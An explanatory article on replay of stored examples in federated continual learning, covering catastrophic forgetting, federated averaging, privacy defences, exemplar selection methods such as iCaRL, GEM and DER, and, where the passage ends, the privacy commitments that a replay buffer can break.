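# Replaying stored examples in federated continual learning, and the privacy constraints on it

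## Learning new classes from data that stays with its owners

Federated continual learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that belong to many owners and keep arriving over the years. The owners, such as hospitals, banks and people with phones, keep their records, train copies of the model on their own machines and share only the results. *Federated Continual Learning* (Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements: raw data stay with the client (the device or institution that holds them), the model takes in new information without starting from scratch, and it keeps its performance on what it learned before.

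The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A neural network trained on new data tends to lose what it learned from earlier data. The simplest remedy that works is replay, keeping some old examples and training on them again, but a data owner who promised to delete those examples cannot use it.

A group of hospitals might train a shared model to recognise diseases from chest scans. In the first year, the scans show pneumonia and tuberculosis. Two years later, a new virus appears. Some hospitals see hundreds of cases and others none, and a clinic that has never treated tuberculosis asks to join. The model now has to recognise every disease that any of them has seen.

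### How a network forgets

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen documented the problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 with simple arithmetic. They trained a small network on 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it got them all right, then on 17 that contain a two. After one pass through the second set, the network could no longer answer the first. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got much worse at first. The damage was catastrophic only when the network trained on the two sets in sequence rather than together.

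The same numerical weights serve everything a network has learned, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the examples at hand. Nothing in that error refers to examples that are gone. In a classifier the effect takes a simple form. The network computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$ that sum to one. Training minimises $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and the derivative of that loss with respect to a score is

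$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A class absent from the new data is never the correct answer, so the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is always positive, and every training step lowers that score. A hospital that trains the model for a month only on cases of the new virus is in effect training it never to answer "tuberculosis".

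How much this hurts depends on what the model has to do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings on this basis. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task, or stage of the data stream, each test case comes from. A doctor who submits a scan would also have to say that the answer is one of the two diseases from the first year. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep arriving, and the model must choose among all of them without being told the task. Diagnosis is normally class-incremental. Being told the task helps a lot. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) points out that if each task contained only one class, naming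 the task would give away the answer.

Van de Ven and colleagues compared three continual-learning settings on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network on ten tasks of ten classes each. Without any protection against forgetting, the network ended with an average accuracy of 61.4% in the task-incremental setting, 18.4% in the domain-incremental setting and 7.7% in the class-incremental setting. Training on all the data at once gave 78.8%, 46.9% and 49.8%, respectively. A network would score about 7.7% if it correctly classified 77% of the images from the last ten classes and none from the other ninety.

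They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It raised the task-incremental score to 76.3% but the class-incremental score to only 8.2%. They hypothesise that, in terms of the hospital example, protecting old weights can preserve the distinction between pneumonia and tuberculosis but gives the network no way to compare either with a virus it never saw alongside them.

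### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and the algorithm that most later work builds on, federated averaging or FedAvg. A central server coordinates the clients. In round $t$:

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them the current global model, with weights $w_t$.
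2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its $n_k$ examples into small batches and makes one or more passes over them. For every batch $b$ it updates its copy by $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size.
3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ back. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it received, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

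$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

If three hospitals take part with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, their models count for 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the average.

Averaging the weights of two networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging relies on this second case, since all clients in a round start from the same $w_t$.

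### What the updates disclose, and two defences

Keeping the examples on the client reduces what the server receives, but the client's update is computed from those examples and can reveal some of them. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple text model in which the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the owner has typed.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is all the server needs to compute the average. The protocol described in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway. Secure aggregation does not hide the sum itself. In an example from *Practical Secure Aggregation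 for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), the sum reveals that at least one user wrote a certain word, but not which user. For the hospitals, it would reveal that at least one of them has treated the new virus.

Differential privacy limits what the result can reveal about any one record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

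$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong protection. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives an equivalent definition in terms of an observer who tries to guess whether the record was present. If the observer wrongly says "present" with probability $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$ and wrongly says "absent" with probability $P_{\mathrm{MD}}$, then $e^{\varepsilon} P_{\mathrm{FA}} + P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1 - \delta$, and the same holds with the two errors exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an observer who wrongly says "present" for 1% of absent patients can detect at most 2.7% of those present. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit rises to more than 99.9%, so saying that a system "has differential privacy" means little without giving $\varepsilon$.

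Training procedures usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to the updates, which reduces accuracy. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that combining secure aggregation with a distributed form of differential privacy gives a provable guarantee against reconstructing an individual's data from the messages.

### Federated class-incremental learning

Plain federated averaging assumes a fixed list of classes. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption, using the example of COVID-19 reaching a network of hospitals. It defines the problem as a sequence of tasks $1, \dots, T$, each with classes that no earlier task contained. A client receives examples of some or all of the new classes and trains the global model on them together with a small memory of old examples. The aim is a single global model that recognises every class seen so far.

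Nobody knows in advance how many tasks there will be, how classes will be distributed among clients, or when a new client will join. At any moment, some hospitals have only examples of old diseases, some also have examples of the new one, and newcomers have only examples of the new one. Dong and colleagues also object to telling the server when and where a new class has appeared, because that information is sensitive. For example, a new class at a hospital could reveal an outbreak.

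Their definition allows each client a memory of real records. *TARGET* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter one, in which a client can read a task's data only during that task. This version is meant for hospitals and research institutes whose rules forbid keeping old data. The two versions have nearly the same name, so two accuracy figures for "federated class-incremental learning" may come from systems with quite different rules about keeping data.

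### Unequal clients and the parameter β

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from the same distribution. Clients' data are usually non-IID. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of skin cancer, which may be more common in Southern Hemisphere countries because of the ozone hole. The paper explains that such differences can harm the global model because each client's training moves its copy towards the weights that best suit its own data. When clients have similar data, the copies end up close together and their average is near the best global weights, but when the data differ, the average can be far from them.

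Real federated datasets are hard to get, so most experimenters take an ordinary dataset and deal it out unevenly. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of shares that add up to one. For each class, the experimenter draws a list $(q_1, \dots, q_N) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\beta)$ and gives client $j$ the fraction $q_j$ of that class's examples. The average share is $1/N$ whatever the value of β, while its variance is

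$$\mathrm{Var}(q_j) = \frac{N-1}{N^2\,(N\beta + 1)}.$$

The smaller β is, the more unevenly each class is divided among clients. With five clients, the average share of a class is 0.2. The standard deviation of the shares is 0.02 at β = 100, which is nearly an even split, 0.21 at β = 0.5, and 0.38 at β = 0.02. It would be 0.4 if one client got the entire class.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used a variant that draws a mix of classes for each client, with a parameter they call α. They divided CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, among 100 clients. With five clients taking part in each round, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% at the skewed end, against 86.0% for ordinary centralised training. No new classes arrived during the experiment, so skew lowers accuracy even without forgetting.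 Adding momentum, a running sum of past updates, to the server's updates kept accuracy above 75%.

Dirichlet splitting appeared in 27% of the papers that *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) surveyed, more than any other method, and *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used. But it imitates only one kind of difference between clients. Data from two hospitals that see the same diseases but use different scanners, or label differently, is also non-IID, and no value of β will reproduce those differences.

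### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on the test examples of task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, collect the standard measures:

$$AA_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}, \qquad AIA_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} AA_i, \qquad FM_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{i<k} a_{i,j} - a_{k,j}\Big).$$

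Average accuracy, $AA_k$, describes the model as it is now, and its value after the last task is the final average accuracy. Average incremental accuracy, $AIA_k$, is the mean of that figure over all stages so far. The forgetting measure, $FM_k$, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced, takes the best accuracy the model ever had on each old task, subtracts the present accuracy, and averages the differences. Invented numbers for the hospitals show how the three relate:

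| Test scans | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases of year 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Diseases of year 2 | – | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Diseases of year 3 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The final average accuracy is 0.62, the average incremental accuracy is 0.75, and the average forgetting is (0.45 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.39. The incremental figure is higher because it includes the easy early stages, so comparing one method's incremental accuracy with another's final accuracy unfairly favors the first. Average forgetting can also be misleading, because a model that never learned a task has no accuracy to lose on it and so scores well.

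### Forgetting in a federated experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran the basic demonstration in 2023. They divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes, spread the data over five clients, and let federated averaging run through the tasks in order with no protection. They compared this with a version that uses knowledge distillation, a technique in which one model (the student) trains to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the global model from the end of the previous task, and the student is the model now in training. The loss has one term for the new labels and one for agreement with the teacher:

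$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\theta_k(x), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\theta_{k-1}(x), \theta_k(x)\big).$$

CE is the usual classification loss, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the balance. In this version the inputs $x$ come only from the new task, so no client keeps an old image. The results are test accuracies in per cent after all five tasks:

| Data split | Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
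|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | Plain averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 82.6 | 16.53 |
| IID | With distillation | 6.8 | 11.5 | 27.1 | 44.45 | 63.2 | 30.61 |
| β = 0.5 | Plain averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 77.3 | 15.49 |
| β = 0.5 | With distillation | 1.6 | 10.65 | 27.75 | 41.3 | 56.65 | 27.59 |
| β = 0.02 | Plain averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 59.0 | 11.82 |
| β = 0.02 | With distillation | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.35 | 28.2 | 54.0 | 17.47 |

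With plain averaging, the final model classifies the last 20 classes well but fails almost completely on the other 80. Distillation recovers some of the old knowledge but lowers performance on the newest task by about 19 points in the IID case.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that non-IID data make forgetting worse. The rows for plain averaging are poor evidence for that, because accuracy on the old tasks is already zero with IID data and cannot fall further. In those rows, skew lowers accuracy on task 5, which is a failure to learn. The ordinary forgetting measure improves slightly, from 0.78 with IID data to 0.74 at β = 0.5, because a model that learned less has less to forget. They therefore add a relative measure, which divides total forgetting by the accuracy that remains on the old tasks, but that accuracy is so close to zero for plain averaging that the ratio isn't very informative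 there either.

The rows with distillation are better evidence. Between the IID split and β = 0.02, average accuracy on the four old tasks drops from 22.5% to 8.3%, while the newest task loses only 9 of its 63 points. Mild skew seems harmless, since the final average at β = 1 was 30.94%, slightly above the IID figure.

Dong and colleagues trace the loss to two sources. Local forgetting happens on a single client, even with no others involved, when new examples vastly outnumber old ones. For example, a hospital in the middle of an outbreak trains on thousands of virus scans and at most a handful of tuberculosis scans, so its copy of the model gets worse at recognising tuberculosis. Global forgetting comes from averaging across clients with different classes. If only one hospital still sees tuberculosis, its copy may recognise the disease well, but the server averages it with copies from many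 hospitals that don't see the disease, or leaves that copy out of the round, and the global model stops recognising tuberculosis.

A remedy for local forgetting may not help with global forgetting. Keeping more old scans at the outbreak hospital would protect its own copy of the model, but a hospital that never had tuberculosis patients has no old tuberculosis scans to keep and must learn about the disease from outside. Khademi Nori, Wang and Kim (2025), in *Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, treat the two separately, using compressed old examples against local forgetting and synthetic data against global forgetting. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues can't be used to measure how much each contributes. In the IID rows, all clients have the same mix of classes, so the collapse there is essentially local forgetting repeated five times. As β shrinks, the clients differ more from each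 other and each client's own data also become more lopsided, and the two effects grow together.

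## Why replaying a few stored examples prevents forgetting

Replay gives the training loss the term for old data that it otherwise lacks. The network trains on the new dataset $D$ together with a buffer $M$ of stored examples from earlier tasks, and minimises

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(w; x, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M} \ell(w; x, y).$$

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) describes the second term as a proxy for the loss on all the old tasks. If the buffer is a random sample of the old data, its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on all the old data, just as a poll of a thousand people can estimate the opinion of a country. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the buffer's size and hardly depends on how much old data there was. But training adjusts the weights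 to suit the particular examples in the buffer, so the loss on the buffer becomes lower than the loss on the old data as a whole, and this gap tends to be wider when the buffer is smaller.

The factor λ sets the weight of the replayed data relative to the new data. Krawczyk and Gepperth, in *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, describe a scheme that gives the new data a weight of $1/i$ during task $i$ and the replayed data a weight of $(i-1)/i$, so that every task counts equally. Many systems fill half of each training batch from the buffer, which amounts to λ = 1.

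### A worked example with two weights

A model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Task A has one example, input (1, 0) with target 1, which the model has learned with weights (1, 0). Task B also has one example, input (1, 1) with target 0, for which the model currently predicts 1.

The gradient of B's loss is a multiple of B's input, (1, 1). Training on B alone therefore lowers both weights by the same amount until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

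The weights (1, −1) fit both tasks. But any pair that sums to zero fits B, and gradient descent on B alone stops at the pair nearest its starting point, which doesn't fit A. With A's example in the buffer, the loss becomes $(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_1 + w_2)^2$, which is zero only at (1, −1). Whenever $w_1$ drops below 1, A's term pushes it back up, so in the end only $w_2$ has changed.

The prediction for A still dips during training, to about 0.73 if the steps are very small, because the error on A starts at zero and only B's gradient acts at first. Hess and colleagues saw the same dip in a real network trained on five tasks. Although they replayed all earlier data, accuracy on the first task dropped sharply whenever a new task began. Such drops are often temporary, but they would matter to a hospital that kept using the model during training. Hess and colleagues tried to remove the drops by changing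 the optimization method, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

Theory gives little help with how large the buffer should be, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) bound the gap between the loss on the training data and the true loss over all tasks. With $m$ buffered and $n$ new examples, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{I/(m+n)}$, where $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about those examples. A larger buffer raises both $m$ and $I$, and they prove that the bound is tightest with a single stored example. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a good network, because a network can do equally badly on training and test data.

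### Experiments with one image per class

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, thought that a model trained directly on a small memory would obviously overfit it. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, trained a model this way. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, used three to tune the settings and trained on the other 17 in sequence, showing each new image only once. Each training step used ten new images and ten from the memory.

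With no memory, average accuracy after the last task was 40.6%. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changes to important weights, reached 41.2%. The replay results depended on the number of stored images per class and on how the system chose them:

| Method | 1 image | 3 images | 5 images | 13 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, latest images of each class | 56.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
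| Replay, random sample of the stream | 53.1 | 59.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| A-GEM (memory used as a constraint) | 54.9 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 |

Replaying 13 images per class, or 2.6% of the data, was enough to match the 68.3% reached by training on all tasks together. Even one image per class cut average forgetting from 0.27 to 0.13. Replay added only 29 seconds to training, which took 87 seconds without it.

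The experiment was easier than the hospitals' problem for two reasons. The network saw each new image only once, which kept the score for joint training low. The test was also task-incremental, so the network only had to choose among five classes.

### Why so few examples can be enough

The network memorised the examples in its buffer, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected. Chaudhry and colleagues investigated why this did so little harm to accuracy, using handwritten digits as the first task and the same digits rotated as the second. The buffer held ten images, one per digit. The network scored 85% on the first task after learning it, but further training on the ten images alone caused overfitting and reduced that score to 40%. Training on the ten images together with the second task gave better accuracy on the first task than training on the second task alone, at every rotation they tried.

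Their explanation is that the new data act as a regulariser, which stops the network from fitting a few examples in an arbitrary way. A network can get ten images right in many ways, most of which are poor ways to recognise digits, and training on thousands of other digits rules out many of these. The benefit shrinks when the tasks have less in common. When the rotation made an upside-down 2 look like a 5, joint training reached only 30% accuracy, compared with 40% from training on the memory alone.

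A second reason is that the network has already learned the old task, so it doesn't have to learn it from the buffer alone. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) compares replay with GDumb, a method that trains a new network on only the stored examples. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with 500 stored images, GDumb reached 23.8% accuracy and replay with a bias correction reached 42.5%. With 2,000 images, the gap narrowed to 48.7% against 54.7%.

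A few stored examples may be enough to keep a model from forgetting a class whose examples lie close together in feature space, the space of vectors that the inner layers compute. The classifier's last layer separates classes with flat boundaries in this space. If training has already brought all tuberculosis scans close together, they will tend to move together when the weights change, so keeping one of them on the right side of a boundary helps keep the others there. A class whose examples lie far apart needs more stored examples.

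*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) supports part of this explanation. Even modest buffers kept the old classes separable in feature space, but the last layer often put the boundaries between them in the wrong place. A small number of stored examples may not determine these boundaries, because many boundaries separate the examples perfectly, and some of those cut through the real population of the class.

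### Choosing which examples to keep

The random sample in the table comes from reservoir sampling, which works on a stream of unknown length. The first $m$ examples fill the buffer. When the $n$-th example arrives after that, the system keeps it with probability $m/n$, overwriting a randomly chosen slot. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, $m/n$, of being in the buffer. An older example was in the buffer with probability $m/(n-1)$ and remains there with probability $(n-1)/n$, which multiply to $m/n$.

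A random sample can miss a class. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, more than a third of the classes will have no exemplar on average. This explains why reservoir sampling did worst in the experiment with one image per class and best with 13. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with a reservoir and switching to a fixed share for each class once any class has only one exemplar left.

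The best-known method with fixed shares is iCaRL, from Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*. With room for $K$ images and $t$ classes seen so far, it keeps $K/t$ per class. It picks them by herding, a procedure that makes the average feature of the chosen images match the average of the whole class. If $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $\mu$ the class average, the $k$-th exemplar is

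$$p_k = \arg\min_x \Big\| \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big[\varphi(x) + \sum_{j<k} \varphi(p_j)\Big] \Big\|.$$

Suppose four images have one-dimensional features 1, 4, 7 and 12, with an average of 6. Herding takes 7 first, because it is closest to 6, and then 4, because 7 and 4 average 5.5. When new classes arrive and each class's share of memory shrinks, the system deletes exemplars from the end of this ordered list, so those that remain still approximate the average. It doesn't need the discarded training data to do this.

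Herding may be unnecessary. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) reports that randomly chosen exemplars did as well in iCaRL, since the features change at every step and images that matched the class average before may not match it afterwards. Chaudhry and colleagues likewise found differences of at most half a point between three ways of choosing one image per class on CIFAR-100. Giving every class a share of the memory seems to matter more than which of its images are stored.

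### Classifying by the nearest average

iCaRL also uses its exemplars at test time. It computes the average feature vector of each class's exemplars and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. An ordinary last layer has a separate weight vector for each class, which goes out of date when the features change. The averages can't go out of date in this way, because the system recomputes them from the stored images with the current network. This only works if the buffer holds the images themselves, not their old features.

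Rebuffi and colleagues switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed. They used CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars and report average incremental accuracy:

| Version | 2 classes per step | 10 classes per step | 50 classes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, no exemplars | 11.7 | 44.4 | 64.5 |
| Exemplars in training only | 57.0 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Exemplars and distillation, ordinary last layer | 36.6 | 59.3 | 68.2 |
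| Full iCaRL | 57.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 |

Exemplars matter most when the classes arrive in many small steps. With two steps of 50 classes each, distillation without exemplars did better than exemplars without distillation. With 50 steps of two classes each, distillation alone nearly failed, and adding distillation to replay made the ordinary last layer much less accurate. Classifying by the nearest class average made up for that loss.

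### Gradient constraints and stored outputs

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the stored examples to constrain each training step instead of training on them directly. Their method, GEM (gradient episodic memory), computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on the new data and a gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the stored examples of each old task $k$. If $g \cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every $k$, a small step along $-g$ shouldn't raise any old loss, and GEM takes it. Otherwise GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that satisfies all the conditions, so the old losses may fall but shouldn't rise.

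Computing a gradient for every old task gets slower as tasks accumulate. A-GEM (averaged GEM) uses a single gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, which it computes, as *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) explains, on a random sample of the examples from all old tasks. When $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} < 0$, it steps along

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

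The two-weight model shows a weakness of this approach. At (1, 0) the error on A is zero, so A's gradient is also zero and doesn't constrain the first step. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, that step leads to (0.9, −0.1). From then on the projection removes the part of B's gradient that would lower $w_1$, and the model ends at (0.9, −0.9). The prediction for A stays at 0.9 because the constraint only prevents further damage. Replay would have brought it back to 1. Similarly, Chaudhry and colleagues found that A-GEM didn't reach perfect accuracy in their networks, even on the examples in its memory.

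Dark Experience Replay, or DER, changes what the buffer holds. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store each example with the scores $z$ that the network gave to all classes at the time. Later training keeps the current scores $h_w(x)$ close to them:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in M}\, \| z - h_w(x) \|^2.$$

The network's scores for a stored scan carry more information than the label alone. If the label is tuberculosis, for example, the scores also include the one the network gave pneumonia. Matching the old model's predictions also helps with language models. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), doing so on replayed text led to the least forgetting, though ordinary training on that text was only slightly worse.

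### Why class-incremental learning needs replay most

Buzzega and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, with and without naming the task at test time. The columns give the total number of stored images and the entries are final average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Class-incr., 200 | Class-incr., 500 | Class-incr., 5,120 | Task-incr., 200 | Task-incr., 500 | Task-incr., 5,120 |
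|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 91.2 | 93.6 | 97.0 |
| GEM | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| A-GEM | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 95.4 |

Without any protection the network scored 19.6% in the class-incremental test and 61.0% in the task-incremental one. Joint training gave 92.2% and 98.3%.

Replay trains the model on old and new classes together, which a class-incremental model needs and a penalty on weight changes cannot provide. When a tuberculosis scan is replayed, the training step raises the score for tuberculosis and lowers the score for the new virus on similar images. A virus scan has the opposite effect, and the boundary settles where the two balance. An online version of elastic weight consolidation, which uses such a penalty, scored 19.5% in the class-incremental test, no better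 than training without protection against forgetting, and 68.3% in the task-incremental test. GEM and A-GEM used old examples, but only to keep updates from worsening performance on old tasks, and they scored near the bottom in the class-incremental test.

With a buffer of 200 images, plain replay raised class-incremental accuracy by 25 points, less than the 30 points it added to task-incremental accuracy. With 5,120 images, the gains were 63 and 36 points. Task-incremental accuracy was already near its ceiling at 200 images, while class-incremental accuracy kept rising as the buffer grew.

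More classes make the problem harder. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a buffer of 200 images raised class-incremental accuracy from 7.9% to only 8.5%. With 5,120 images, plain replay reached 27.4%, and DER with an extra term for the true labels reached 39.0%. Joint training reached 60.0%. The good results with one image per class don't carry over to a model that must choose among hundreds of diseases.

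### The bias toward new classes

Small buffers also leave the training data unbalanced. Suppose a network has learned 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and now learns the last 20, with 500 images for each new class and 25 exemplars for each old one. The old classes supply 2,000 of the 12,000 training images. If each class's score includes a learned constant, then at the minimum of the loss the average probability the network gives a class equals that class's share of the training data. The network will therefore give the old classes a total probability of about one sixth on average, although they make up four fifths of the test images.

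*Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls this task-recency bias and shows it in the last layer, where recent classes have larger weights and bias terms. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) describes a direct test on CIFAR-100, with the classes learned in five steps. After ordinary training with exemplars, the experimenters froze the features and retrained only the last layer on all the old and new data. Final accuracy rose by 20%, so much of the lost accuracy was due to the last layer.

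A system with a small buffer cannot retrain on all the data, so the same paper proposes a simpler correction, BiC. After each training session, BiC leaves the old classes' scores unchanged and replaces each new class's score $o_k$ with $\alpha o_k + \beta$. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ takes only a small amount of data. If class frequency were the only problem in the example above, the right values would be $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \ln(25/500) \approx -3.0$, which would cancel the new classes' twentyfold advantage.

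Other corrections act during training. One adds a short final phase with equal numbers of images from every class. Another gives the replayed data more weight in the loss, which Krawczyk and Gepperth found especially helpful for long sequences of tasks. Neither adds information about the old classes, and both make the network rely more on the same few exemplars. BiC adjusts all the new classes' scores by the same rule and cannot repair a misplaced boundary between two old classes.

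### When replay increases forgetting

A buffer that represents only part of an old task can reduce forgetting of that part while increasing forgetting of the rest. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved that this can make replay worse than no replay. They proved it for linear regression with more weights than any one task can determine. The data have no noise, a single set of weights fits every task, and the model trains on each task until its error is zero.

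A small version of their worst case uses a model with three weights, all starting at zero. Ten tasks contain the example $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ with target 0, and one of them also contains $x_2 = (1,1,1)$ with target 0. The model already fits both. The eleventh task contains only $x_3 = (0,1,0)$ with target 1.

- Without replay, the weights move to (0, 1, 0). The prediction for $x_1$ is still correct, but the prediction for $x_2$ is off by 1. Averaged over the ten old tasks, the squared error is 0.1.
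- With replay of $x_2$ alone, the nearest weights that fit both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The prediction for $x_2$ is correct, but the prediction for $x_1$ is off by 0.5 in all ten tasks, and the average squared error is 0.25.

With more tasks of this kind, the first figure shrinks towards zero and the second stays at 0.25. Replaying both examples would lead to (0, 1, −1), which fits everything.

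This case depends on an unlucky choice of example, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. In their setting, replay is harmless if there would have been no forgetting without it, and harmless on average if the two tasks are far enough apart. They measure this distance as the smallest angle between the set of weight changes that leave predictions on the first task unchanged and the corresponding set for the second task. The angle must be at least 45 degrees.

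Neural networks can show the same effect, though the evidence is small-scale. When Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a network to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When the network instead learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them depends heavily on which examples the buffer holds.

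## Which privacy commitments a buffer of past data breaks

Data owners who join a federation have usually promised not to keep or share old examples freely. A hospital, for example, may have promised to keep its scans on its own machines and to send out only what training needs, which recipients may keep only briefly. It may also have promised to delete scans once their purpose or retention period ends, and to let patients request erasure of their scans. Whether a buffer breaks these promises depends mostly on who holds it.

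### What each promise forbids

Locality, the promise that raw data stay with the client, is part of the definition of federated learning. It forbids copying an exemplar to the server or to another client, however well the recipient protects it, but does not limit how long the client keeps its own exemplars. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not require locality, so hospitals commit to it in their agreement with one another or in what they tell patients. But sending a scan to another hospital counts as processing personal data under the GDPR and needs a legal ground, such as the patient's consent.

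Minimisation has an engineering sense and a legal one. In the engineering sense, each client sends only what one specific computation needs, the server combines the updates as soon as it can, and nobody keeps the individual updates afterwards. Kairouz and McMahan (2019) describe federated learning as embodying focused collection and minimisation. The link dates from the start of the field, when a 2016 paper referred to a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy, as the privacy association IAPP recounts in *Federated learning supporting data minimization in AI*. A server that collects exemplars because it may need them in later years breaks this commitment, since it gathers data before any specific computation needs it.

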